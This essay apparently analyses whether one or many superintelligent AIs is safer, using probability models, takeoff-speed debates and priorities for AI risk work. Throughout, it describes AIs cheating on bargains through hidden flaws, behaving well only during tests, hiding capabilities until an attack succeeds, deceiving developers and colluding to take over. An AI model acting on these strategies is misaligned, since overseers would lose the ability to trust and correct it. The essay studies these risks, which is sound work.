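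The new AI would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though two AIs with different goals had made it. Neither would have needed to win a war or have a long lead. Humans might have no place in such a bargain, so the result for them could be much the same as if a single AI had won.

AIs might also commit to cooperating without merging. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects if not. When both players submit this program, both cooperate, and they don't need to trust each other, because if either submitted a different program, the other's would defect and the switch would gain nothing. But even a harmless difference between the two programs would make both defect. Later researchers designed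 programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate too.

Nobody can yet prove such things about a large language model from the billions of learned numbers that make it up. Tests would help, but an AI that recognized a test could behave well until it was over. An AI could also show its rival one set of numbers while using a different set to run its factories. The rival would have to inspect the computers running the factories to rule this out.

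Both AIs would have a strong incentive to cheat. In the example, suppose the stronger AI could hide a flaw in the new AI that would later give it all 100 units, but the deal would collapse into war if the weaker AI found the flaw. The stronger AI would get 100 units if it cheated successfully and 42 on average if it were caught, compared with 57 from an honest deal, so it would gain by cheating if its chance of success were above about 26 percent. For the weaker AI, which would get 43 units from an honest deal and 28 on average from a war, the threshold is about 21 percent. Each AI would therefore need to catch roughly three-quarters or more of the other's attempts for either to count on an honest deal.

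The agents in the July incident ran into a simple version of this problem. Anyone could post under any name on their message board, and on July 13 one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. A signature proves which agent sent a promise, but not that the agent will keep it. Signatures also protect only agents that check them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without doing so. In a larger bargain, an AI that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games would keep its word until the others could no longer punish it.

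While people still controlled the computers, they could also make it harder for the AIs to side with one another. The AIs would have to negotiate in secret, and any of them might do better by reporting the plot than by joining it. An AI would be less likely to gain by reporting if all of them were misaligned and expected people to retrain or replace them, because an informer could not be sure of being spared.

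Much more capable AIs might overcome the technical obstacles by designing successors that are simple enough in structure for other AIs to check. They would probably have to be better than people at designing AI before they could do this. Several AIs might therefore behave as rivals early in a takeoff and as a single agent later, and people could benefit from the rivalry only in the early period. In a takeoff of a few weeks, that period could end before any government had decided which AI to support.

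## How much the number changes the expected outcome

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their preference for several AIs partly on a thought experiment. Suppose each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, and humanity can have either one superintelligence that has defeated all the others or a large population of superintelligences that compete and cooperate. By the law of large numbers, about 10 percent of the AIs in the large population would almost certainly be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans are more likely to survive if a tenth of many AIs are aligned than if the only AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned.

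Whether they are right depends on how good a world where 10 percent of AIs are aligned would be for humans. Suppose each AI has an independent chance p = 0.1 of being aligned. We can compare one AI with ten equally powerful ones by scoring outcomes from 0, where humans lose everything, to 1, the best possible future.

### One AI against ten

If the AIs divide the world's resources peacefully and each uses its part as it likes, the outcome might be proportional to the aligned AIs' share. A single AI with a 10 percent chance of being aligned then gives an expected score of 0.1. Ten such AIs include one aligned AI on average, so the expected score is still 0.1. But with ten AIs, the chance of getting nothing falls from 90 to 35 percent, and the chance of getting everything falls from 10 percent to one in ten billion.

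One aligned AI might be enough for a good outcome, for instance if it could secure land and energy for humans and defend them. If each of n AIs independently has probability p of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, that chance is 0.1 for one AI and about 0.65 for ten.

But if a single misaligned AI can ruin everything, perhaps by releasing a deadly virus, all ten must be aligned. The chance of that is p^n, which is practically zero when p is 0.1. Even when p is 0.9, the chance of a good outcome falls from 0.9 with one AI to 0.35 with ten.

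Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same arithmetic to agents who all mean well but sometimes misjudge what would be good. In one example, each of four agents can take a harmful action alone and has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. Having many AIs could therefore do harm even if all of them were perfectly aligned, unless they agreed not to act without the others' consent.

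If the AIs did agree, having several would help. In a 2004 mailing-list discussion, Mark Waser imagined four friendly AIs, one of which had changed its own goals in a way that later proved catastrophic. The other three had not made the change, so they outvoted that AI and had the change reversed. Yudkowsky replied that one AI could contain the same safeguard. He compared AIs to messengers who may collapse on the road. If a messenger has three vital organs and each fails 10 percent of the time, the message has a 73 percent chance of arriving. Sending two messengers raises the chance to 93 percent, but sending one messenger with two of each organ raises it to 97 percent. Waser had already argued that one AI with enough internal divisions should count as several AIs.

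Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humans may need a "critical mass" of aligned AIs. Suppose this means at least three out of ten, and each AI has an independent probability p of being aligned. If p is 0.1, the chance that at least three are aligned is 0.07, slightly worse than the 0.1 chance with one AI. If p is 0.5, the chance is 0.95, much better than 0.5 with one AI. The two options are about equal when p is 0.13.

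In a larger population, luck matters less. With a hundred AIs and p at 0.1, the chance that at least 5 are aligned is 98 percent, but the chance that at least 20 are is only 0.2 percent. In the thought experiment, a large population therefore has better odds than a single AI if the critical mass is below a tenth of the AIs, and a single AI has much better odds if the critical mass is well above a tenth. Bostrom and colleagues mention a similar result, Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member of a large group is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is nearly always right.

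### When a small share is enough

The value of a share also depends on what people want from the future. In a footnote to his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky imagines a million cooperating AIs, one of which is friendly, so a millionth of the universe goes to things humans value. He points out that this is a lot of matter and energy, and that anyone who sees diminishing value in extra people or extra years of life would probably consider it most of what there was to gain.

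Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) puts the number of galaxies that a civilization from Earth could affect at 20 billion, so a millionth is 20,000 galaxies. Suppose someone values x galaxies at x/(x + 1,000). The first thousand galaxies are worth half of the maximum, and 20,000 are worth 95 percent of it. This person would much rather have a guaranteed millionth than a 10 percent chance of everything, which is worth 10 percent of the maximum. A linear valuer, who values every galaxy equally, would consider the 10 percent chance 100,000 times better than the guarantee.

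The two would also disagree about the ten AIs. If the AIs divide the universe equally, one aligned AI gets 2 billion galaxies, which the first person values almost as much as the whole universe. That person would value the ten AIs at about 0.65, as if one aligned AI were enough, while the linear valuer would put them at 0.1, the same as one AI.

Yudkowsky's concession holds only if the value of each additional share of the universe falls quickly. If value grows with the square root of the share, the expected value is about 0.25 with ten AIs, well above the 0.1 with one. But under the same assumption, a millionth of the universe is worth only a thousandth as much as the whole.

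*No Easy Eutopia* argues that many people who believe value has an upper limit should act like linear valuers anyway. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilizations beyond our reach, everything humanity could add is a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, even a curve that flattens out is almost straight. The argument doesn't apply to views that limit the value of the difference humanity makes, but Forethought considers those views less plausible.

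The outcome also depends on what the other AIs do with the rest of the universe. Filling galaxies with paperclips would merely waste them, but some AIs might create minds that suffer. Suppose someone totals good and bad separately, using the same formula for suffering but with a minus sign. If the other AIs filled even a millionth of the universe with suffering, those 20,000 galaxies would cancel the good in the friendly AI's 20,000. Yudkowsky's concession therefore depends on nearly all the misaligned AIs doing nothing terrible with their shares.

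An aligned AI might also get more than its share through trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes one group that wants a comfortable society in the Milky Way and another that wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The first can keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the second, and both get nearly everything they want. Such a trade could work even for very small minorities. But two parties that both want as many resources as possible usually gain little from trading, unless they can use the same resources for both purposes. An aligned AI acting for people who want as many resources as possible would therefore have little to offer an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible.

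Forethought also warns that an AI could commit itself to creating suffering unless the aligned AI handed over its resources. If the aligned AI gave in, its share would shrink, and if it refused, the outcome might deserve a score below zero. With only one AI, there would be no rival to extort.

### When the AIs succeed or fail together

All the figures for ten AIs so far assume that the ten chances are independent. In January 2004 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested scattering AIs across space, because it might be much easier to build AIs with a 1 or 20 percent chance of being friendly than one with a 99.99 percent chance. Yudkowsky objected that the chances are linked, because every copy will have any flaw that its makers don't know how to fix. He compared the plan to hiding a lottery ticket under a hat, deciding that it has a 20 percent chance of being the winner, and calculating that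 lifting the hat 20 times gives a 99 percent chance of seeing the winning number.

A p of 0.1 can mean two things. A training method might produce an aligned AI in a tenth of attempts, more or less at random, so ten attempts give ten separate chances. Or people might be 10 percent confident that the method works at all, in which case ten AIs that rely on it share one chance.

Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the ten AIs share one outcome, so that all are aligned or none are, and that otherwise their chances are independent. The chance that at least one is aligned is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.65, or about 0.21 instead of 0.65. Even an unlimited number of AIs could raise it only to 0.28. The 0.8 is arbitrary. Today's models share many mistakes but differ widely in how readily they cooperate, so the evidence supports neither complete independence nor complete correlation.

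Correlation helps if one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe. With p at 0.9, it raises the chance that all ten AIs are aligned from 0.35 to 0.79. This gives people who mainly fear a single rogue AI a reason to want every company to copy the most reliable method, whereas people who hope for at least one aligned AI have a reason to prefer that companies try different methods.

Variety could also help if no AI is aligned, provided that the AIs err in different directions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults AIs built by drug companies, each of which favors its maker's products. Suppose drug A would do a patient 6 units of good and drug B would do 5. The AI from A's maker values the drugs at 8 and 3, and the AI from B's maker values them at 4 and 7. Neither AI has the doctor's values, but the average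 of their values is 6 and 5, the same as the doctor's. Collina and colleagues prove that if a user's values are close to some weighted average of the AIs' values, competition between the AIs can serve the user about as well as one aligned AI would.

They also tested whether such averages are likely to exist by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then judge them again with each of 100 reworded versions of its instructions. The best weighted combination of the judgments from the reworded versions matched the original judgments substantially better than those from any single version did.

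This requires the AIs' errors to offset one another. If every company's AI overrated drugs compared with surgery, no weighting would correct the bias. The doctor also makes the final decision, and the AIs can influence it only through what they tell her, so the result is more relevant to AIs that advise people than to AIs that no longer need anyone's approval.

### Comparing the number of AIs with their alignment

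Adding nine AIs changes the expected outcome, as does raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 for a single AI. The table gives the expected score for each change.

| What a good outcome requires | One AI, p = 0.1 | Ten independent AIs, p = 0.1 | Ten correlated AIs, p = 0.1 | One AI, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular: the score equals the aligned share | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| At least one aligned AI | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
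| At least three aligned out of ten | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| No misaligned AI | 0.10 | Almost 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The number of AIs makes a larger difference than better alignment in only one case, when one aligned AI is enough and the chances are independent. In that case, seven AIs at this level of p would do better than a single AI with p at 0.5. But if the probability of a shared draw is above about 27 percent, even ten AIs do worse than that single AI. In the other rows, going from one AI to ten at this level of p gains nothing or does harm, while better alignment gains 0.4.

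If someone who doesn't know which row is right weights them all equally, ten independent AIs score 0.21 on average and ten correlated ones 0.12, compared with 0.10 for one AI and 0.50 for one AI with better alignment. Equal weights are as arbitrary as the other assumptions. But no choice of weights would make ten correlated AIs score higher than the better-aligned single AI, because every row in the correlated column is below 0.25.

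When p is high, the number of AIs can matter more than raising p further. If p is 0.9 and one misaligned AI is enough to ruin everything, going from one AI to ten independent ones lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.55, while perfectly aligning the single AI would raise it by only 0.1.

The number of AIs also affects how much improving alignment helps. If humans need at least three aligned AIs out of ten, raising each AI's chance of being aligned from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the chance of a good outcome from 0.07 to 0.95, more than twice the gain with a single AI. If one misaligned AI is enough to cause a bad outcome, raising each AI's chance of being aligned from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.09 to the chance of a good outcome with one AI, but with ten independent AIs it raises that chance from 0.35 to 0.90. Having several AIs is therefore often a reason to work harder on alignment.

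### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows what p is. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) identifies conditions under which an AI that passes its tests can still cause a catastrophe. But estimating how probable that is requires assuming how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Assuming that simpler goals are more likely doesn't settle the probability, because a goal's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it.

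*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, and uses 15 percent for catastrophes more broadly, including a permanent loss of human control. Setting p, the chance that one particular AI is aligned, at 0.1 is much gloomier than many forecasts, although these forecasts don't measure p itself. If p were 0.85, adding nine more AIs could raise the chance of a good outcome by at most 0.15, but would lower it to 0.20 if one misaligned AI could ruin everything.

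The ten AIs in the illustration are equally powerful, which is unlikely. If one held 91 percent of the power and the others 1 percent each, aligned AIs could reach a 30 percent share only if the largest were aligned. The chance of that is 0.1, the same as with a single AI.

The illustration also leaves out war. Suppose one aligned AI is enough as long as the AIs don't fight a war that kills everyone. Ten independent AIs are then better than one if the chance of such a war is below about 85 percent, and ten correlated AIs are better if it is below 52 percent. If the outcome instead follows the aligned share, any chance of such a war makes ten AIs worse than one for a linear valuer.

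The number of competitors may also affect p, because a race leaves less time for safety work. If one aligned AI is enough, ten independent AIs remain better than one as long as p stays above about 1 percent, or about 4 percent if the ten are correlated. Competition can also reduce the power of AIs that start out aligned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that systems that don't put power first will probably lose influence to those that do. If the aligned AIs' share shrank from a tenth to a hundredth, someone who values resources linearly would lose nine-tenths of what they had secured, but someone content with a few thousand galaxies would lose almost nothing.

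The illustration also gives humans a score of zero whenever every AI is misaligned, no matter how many there are. In his 2004 message, Yudkowsky defended this by arguing that making AIs treat humans well is much the same problem "whether N=1000 or N=1". He asked why a threat serious enough to make two AIs treat humans as near-equals wouldn't also work on one AI with both sets of goals.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers misaligned AIs far stronger than humans. It treats humans as better placed when such an AI must compete with rivals for what humans produce than when it has no rivals, because humans can then threaten to work for another AI. If this bargaining power secured a life that people rated at 0.2, having several AIs would be worth 0.2 even with p at zero, as long as the AIs wanted something that humans made.

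## What each picture implies for making AI risk a priority

The expected benefit of working on a danger now is the product of four quantities: how much the world would lose, how likely the loss is, what share of the risk early work could remove, and what share of that work nobody else would do in time. The number of AIs and the speed of takeoff affect all four, often in opposite directions.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a single AI suddenly takes over. Early work could remove 5 percent of that risk, and others would do a fifth of the work anyway. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.0004 of everything at stake. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that many AIs, advancing over decades, cause an equally large loss. Early work could remove only 2 percent of that risk, and others would do four-fifths of the work anyway. The expected benefit is again 0.0004 (0.1 × 0.02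 × 0.2). If the loss is the death of everyone alive, that is about three million lives in either case. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an unlikely danger that leaves no time to react can deserve as much early work as one that is ten times as likely.

The loss is largest if one misaligned AI wins, because it takes everything. Several AIs might leave humans a share, though a war between them could also kill everyone. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, Hanson doesn't think AI would destroy much more future value than other scenarios. He wants futurists to study scenarios roughly in proportion to their probability, with some extra weight for extreme ones.

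The value of early work depends on how much time will be left later. In a slow takeoff, people twenty years from now could experiment on AIs that don't exist yet, and money invested at 5 percent a year would have grown 2.7-fold by then. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson accepted that AI will deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but said that "probably now isn't the right time". Waiting only makes sense if there is enough time left, and there is almost none if the forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 are right.

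A slow takeoff also gives other people more reason to work on AI risk. Small accidents would frighten customers and regulators, and companies would lose money on AIs that misbehave. In a sudden takeoff, these pressures would come too late.

### Hanson's figure of under 1 percent

In the comments on *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a reader could not recall Hanson ever giving a sudden takeoff more than a 5 percent chance. Hanson replied that his estimate of under 1 percent was for a single AI suddenly taking over the world and, for example, killing or enslaving everyone. He added, "Need I repeat that even a 1% risk is serious?" A 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

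In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he gives a lower figure for such a scenario, "much less than one percent". It requires a technology that advances in very large jumps, improves abilities broadly, and stays secret within one project for a long time, and he considers each of these rare. It also requires owners who test and monitor a very profitable AI without noticing that its goals have changed radically. If the three properties were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, all three would occur together one time in a thousand, which would still mean eight million deaths on average. The properties may not be independent, though, because a project that makes a big enough jump needs to keep its secret only briefly.

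Hanson and Yudkowsky were also estimating the probability of somewhat different events. In the part of their 2008 debate that begins with *True Sources of Disagreement*, Hanson took the scenario to involve growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, or some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky said he expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude, or about 7 to 20 doublings, before it could build molecular machines. Someone could be almost certain that sixty doublings in a week won't happen and still give Yudkowsky's version a chance of several percent.

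Hanson's figure leaves out wars between AIs and the gradual loss of human influence. Even so, he wrote in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that the sudden takeover ("foom") was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk now. These positions are consistent if people can deal with the other dangers when they arrive. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his reason for thinking they can. He expects the next great economic transition to take roughly a decade, which seems to him plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems. The post replies that it's unclear how he can infer this from the lengths of earlier transitions. Even if he is right about the decade, people could notice a problem and still not know how to fix it.

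### The argument that gradual progress removes much of the case

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticized the classic arguments in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). He accepted that AI might change the world as much as farming or industry did, but asked whether this should influence what anyone does today. Someone in 1700 who foresaw the steam engine would have known that an enormous change was coming, but might have had no idea how to make it go better. The importance of a transformation therefore shows how much is at stake, but is little evidence of what early work can achieve.

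In a podcast interview with Howie Lempel, published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), Garfinkel criticised the older arguments for tending to assume a "brain in a box". In this scenario, AI changes the world fairly little until someone builds one system that can do nearly everything a person can, and that system then quickly becomes far more capable. If abilities instead arrive smoothly and in many separate systems, people will meet milder versions of the safety problems first. Developers also tend to shape a system's abilities and goals together. For instance, nobody would buy a cleaning robot that smashes vases to reach the dust, so its makers have to fix its goals before they can sell it.

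80,000 Hours (2020), a career advice organization, reports that Garfinkel supported the continued growth of the AI risk field and considered work on AI among the very best ways to do good. But he thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the weight people placed on them.

The same dispute resumed in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, partly because humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning it. Collier objected in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that the argument depends on a fast takeoff, which the book barely defends. She thinks people will have more than one attempt if progress is continuous, even if it is quite fast. She argued that the claim of a single attempt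 assumes today's AIs differ so much from a superintelligence that studying them can teach us nothing.

Collier also thought the book's policy proposals depended on the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky and Soares expect. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She traced this proposal to a specific set of beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. Someone who expects several comparable AIs might prefer rules that keep them comparable.

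A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, took the argument about trial and error further. The commenter expected AIs to gain control in waves, without any single system taking over. Developers could release an imperfect AI, see how it fails and correct the next one, as they did after the hostile behavior of Microsoft's Sydney. The commenter compared this to genetically engineered people who become more capable with each generation. These people might eventually hold most of the world's wealth and high offices, but at no point would one "superhuman" have had to be designed right the first time.

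This comparison supports the claim about trial and error better than the claim that humans would be safe. Ordinary people in the example still end up with little power. Whether that is a disaster depends on what the engineered people want. Another participant warned that the point of no return might come long before anyone noticed a takeover.

### The argument that the case survives

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms (2025), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the book's main claims, including that superintelligence is possible, that nobody knows how to give it the right values, that training for ability produces unintended goals, and that nearly any AI will find power useful. None of these depends on takeoff speed. In the book's fictional disaster, too, an AI called Sable becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost. One reader of *More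 Was Possible* pointed out that Sable considers improving itself rapidly but decides against it because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem.

Harms agreed that slow progress helps, since people can learn from weaker AIs, but argued that they would still get only one attempt at handling an AI strong enough to take over. Similarly, someone who has to deflect an asteroid may know a lot about spacecraft and still have just one chance. Failures with AIs too weak to take over are practice at a related and probably easier task.

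Replying in the comments, Collier conceded that her original wording about an intelligence explosion had been too extreme, but maintained that the book needs a radical break between earlier AIs and the dangerous one. In the story, engineers leave Sable to think overnight for sixteen hours with a new method, and it works out how to escape. She also argued that no level of intelligence is enough by itself for an AI to take over the world, because its success also depends on the state of the world. There might be a wide range of ability in which AIs exceed human experts but can't defeat everyone. Biologists had told her, for example, that the kind of bioengineering in such stories would take many slow experiments. What happens in that range would depend on how people and other AIs responded.

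Suppose failure becomes irreversible once an AI's ability reaches a threshold of 100. If each version is 5 percent more capable than the last, the last version below the threshold is at least 95 percent as capable as the first one to reach it. If each version is ten times as capable, it may be only 10 percent as capable. Harms is right that some AI is the first to cross the threshold in both cases, and Collier is right that people would be much better prepared for it in the gradual case. But nobody knows where the threshold is, and an AI just below it may have reason to behave well until it has crossed.

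*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example of an AI that waits before acting. The AI wants to destroy humanity and has an IQ of 200, but it needs an IQ of 800 to build the weapon. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best strategy is to hide its ability for a year, until it reaches 800. Progress would then look slow to outsiders, even though the AI's ability had grown smoothly.

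In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that a task can allow only one attempt even if it unfolds gradually. One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982 engineers sent it new battery software, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so nobody could send a correction. Another is France, which spent years fortifying its borders before the Second World War. It expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, leaving time to move troops there. The Germans got through faster, and France learned this too late to respond.

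Yudkowsky imagines a French official saying before the Second World War that France could get Russia to invade Germany, so that France's enemies would cancel each other out. He replies that such a plan may make ruin less likely but doesn't make it reversible. But France did regain its independence in 1944, because other powers were still fighting Germany. A defeat by one of several comparable AIs might likewise be reversible if another AI had the strength and a reason to reverse it, whereas nobody would be left to reverse a defeat by a single dominant AI.

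Christiano thinks AI is dangerous even though he considers a slow takeoff more likely than a fast one, which he gave about a one-in-three chance. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Output would grow by about 19 percent a year during those four years, far faster than the world economy ever has, so even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. Companies and governments would come to rely on powerful AIs before anyone had a superintelligence.

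In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described how this could go wrong. AIs would become very good at achieving what people can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, while the things people care about got worse. Training might also favor AIs that seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well while society was stable, but a war or natural disaster could set off failures in many automated systems at once, and people might never regain control. Carlsmith similarly concluded that the type of takeoff doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

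Collier disputes the book's certainty more than the seriousness of the risk. She wrote that she would agree with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies. The philosopher William MacAskill likewise distinguished the book's near certainty from a 10 percent chance of ruin in the comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He rejects the book's claim, but he has written that the world needs to slow the intelligence explosion. Among these critics, only Hanson concludes that society should mostly wait. The others would still treat AI risk as a priority, though they differ about which work is most useful.

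### When several AIs take off quickly together

Most of this dispute is about speed. Garfinkel and Collier put their hopes in milder failures that come early enough to learn from. A slow takeoff might provide these even if one company were far ahead, but several AIs taking off together within a month would not. Harms sees no reason why this couldn't happen, and made it the premise of a novel, *Crystal Society* (2016). Yudkowsky and Soares allow for thousands of superhuman AIs that all wait until an attack would succeed, and think it is hard to predict whether a single AI will dominate.

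Five AIs advancing at once are a poor substitute for five attempts in a row, because nobody can use the failure of one to correct the design of the next. If one laboratory discovered on day 10 of a 30-day takeoff that its AI was deceiving its developers, the discovery could help the other four laboratories only if all five had arranged beforehand to share such findings immediately and to be ready to stop.

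Having several AIs still changes what counts as the one attempt. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith separates two situations. In the first, some AI could take over without help from other AIs, which the world can avoid by making itself strong enough relative to each AI. In the second, a group of AIs could take over if they coordinated. He thinks the second is harder to avoid while superhuman AIs work throughout the economy, but a disaster then requires the AIs to cooperate.

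Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of being willing to join a takeover:

| Situation | Chance that enough AIs are willing |
|---|---|
| One AI, able to take over alone | 10% |
| Five independent AIs, each able to take over alone | 41% |
| Five independent AIs, any three of which could take over together | 0.9% |
| Five AIs that are all willing or all unwilling, any three of which could take over together | 10% |

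Having several AIs therefore reduces the danger only if none can win alone and their dispositions differ. If the five are either all willing or all unwilling, the risk is still 10 percent, as with one AI, unless the willing AIs fail to coordinate. In a fast takeoff, the case for early work is then about as strong with several AIs as with one, but the work has to reach more developers.

### How the useful work differs

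*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on the ability to influence governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right beforehand. In a sudden takeoff, alignment theory has to be ready in advance, but whoever builds the first AI can apply it without persuading anyone else. In a slow one, there is more time to experiment, but the outcome depends on the usual competition between companies and countries, and nobody is in control.

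The number of AIs adds a further difference:

| Work | One AI, fast | Several AIs, fast | Several AIs, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the leading project careful | Could decide the outcome | Protects against only one of the AIs | Others may copy its methods or undercut it |
| Safety standards for all developers | Protect against an unexpected winner | Have to be in force before takeoff | Governments can improve them after each failure |
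| Cooperation between AIs | Of no use after one has won | Could prevent a war | Developers can test it on weaker AIs first |
| Institutions that keep humans in play | Last only if the winner wants them to | Have to work without waiting for people | Have time to adapt |

Even someone who is sure that one AI will win has to work out which project will build it. If three companies are equally likely to be ahead when takeoff begins, persuading one of them to be careful has a one-in-three chance of affecting the winner. The lead among today's companies has changed within weeks, so standards that cover all three may be the better choice. They are less useful if they slow down the careful companies while a reckless one ignores them.

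Work on cooperation between AIs can backfire. If AIs can verify one another's promises, they can avoid a war, but they can also agree to take what humans own. Such work is safer if it develops agreements that humans, or an AI acting for them, can join and check.

### One joint project or several rivals

Governments could influence how many AIs take off. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Others have proposed an international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European center for particle physics. A joint project would have less reason to race and could test its systems for longer. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he would prefer more secrecy in the field because secrecy favors local concentrations of intelligence, which made him feel slightly better about the outcome.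 The main argument against a joint project is that whoever controls it might use it to seize power.

Suppose, for example, that with several rivals there is a 30 percent chance that misaligned AI causes a disaster and, if it doesn't, a 5 percent chance that a small group seizes power. The chance of avoiding both is 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67 percent. If a joint project cut the risk from misalignment to 10 percent but raised the risk of a seizure of power to 20 percent, that chance would rise to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. The joint project would be worse if it raised the risk of a seizure above about 26 percent. People who agree completely about alignment could therefore disagree about the joint project because they trust governments to different degrees.

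A joint project can also lead to the single-AI picture. Suppose the two leading companies are a week apart and the next project, in another country, is six months behind. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI wins if its attack takes less time than the lag and the second AI's defense combined. If an attack takes 60 days and a defense 30, neither leading company's AI can defeat the other, because the lag and the defense add up to only 37 days. If the companies merge their projects, the nearest rival is about 180 days behind, and the joint project's AI can easily win. Merging would end the race between the companies, but the outcome would then depend on one AI and the people in charge of it.

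Some people want their country to have such a lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies might have the most powerful models, at least for a time. Since AI can help to build better AI, he thought they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. But a country that expects to lose permanently has a strong reason to steal the leader's models, cut back on its own safety work or attack before the leader finishes. An international project would avoid much of this if all the leading countries joined, but it would then have no outside rival to restrain it.

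Rival companies have options between merging and competing freely. They could stay separate but share safety methods, report dangerous behavior to one another and agree in advance on what would make them all stop. This would keep several independent groups in control while removing some of the pressure to race. It depends on inspections, because a company that secretly kept going while the others stopped could end up with a bigger lead than it had before.

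### Work that helps in both pictures

Reducing the alignment tax, which is the extra time, money and computing power needed to make an AI safe, helps regardless of how many AIs there are. In the single-AI picture, a careful project has to do the extra work and still finish first. If it would otherwise need 200 more days and is 30 days ahead, the extra work can lengthen that time by up to 15 percent. In the several-AI picture, many developers have to be willing to accept the tax. Suppose each of five companies, deciding independently, has a 95 percent chance of accepting a small tax but only a 50 percent chance of accepting a large one. The chance that all five accept is then 77 percent for the small tax and 3 percent for the large one.

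Protecting the files that contain an AI is also useful either way, because it stops a reckless group from running a stolen copy of the leading AI and stops one of several rivals from crippling the others. With better methods for detecting deception, a leading project would know when to stop, and rival projects could check one another's claims. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research would help people tell which picture is accurate, as long as the laboratories share the results.

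Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the most neglected defense against AI risks is societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their position lies between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They expect AI to transform the world, but at a pace that depends more on how people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence.

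In a slow takeoff with many AIs, resilience would limit the damage from each failure through fast software repairs, vaccine stockpiles, and power grids that people can run by hand. It would also make the world stronger relative to each AI, which Carlsmith recommends so that no AI can take over alone. Resilience might only delay an AI that is far ahead of everyone, and if Byrnes is right, such an AI would find weaknesses that nobody had thought to fix. But even a short delay could matter if other AIs were a few weeks behind. The defenses would have to exist before takeoff, because organizations that change slowly could not build them during it.

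The choice between work that helps in both pictures and work that helps mainly in one depends on how likely each picture seems. Suppose the danger is equally great in both, and three projects would cost the same. Helping the leading laboratory would remove 10 percent of the risk in the single-AI picture and 1 percent in the several-AI picture. Strengthening institutions would remove none of the risk in the single-AI picture and 4 percent in the several-AI picture. Making alignment cheaper would remove 5 percent in the single-AI picture and 3 percent in the several-AI picture. Making alignment cheaper is then the best choice for anyone who puts the probability of the single-AI picture between about 17 and 29 percent. Below that range, strengthening institutions is better, and above it, helping the leading laboratory is. Each kind of work would also achieve less per dollar as more people took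 it up, so a large funder would have reason to support all three.
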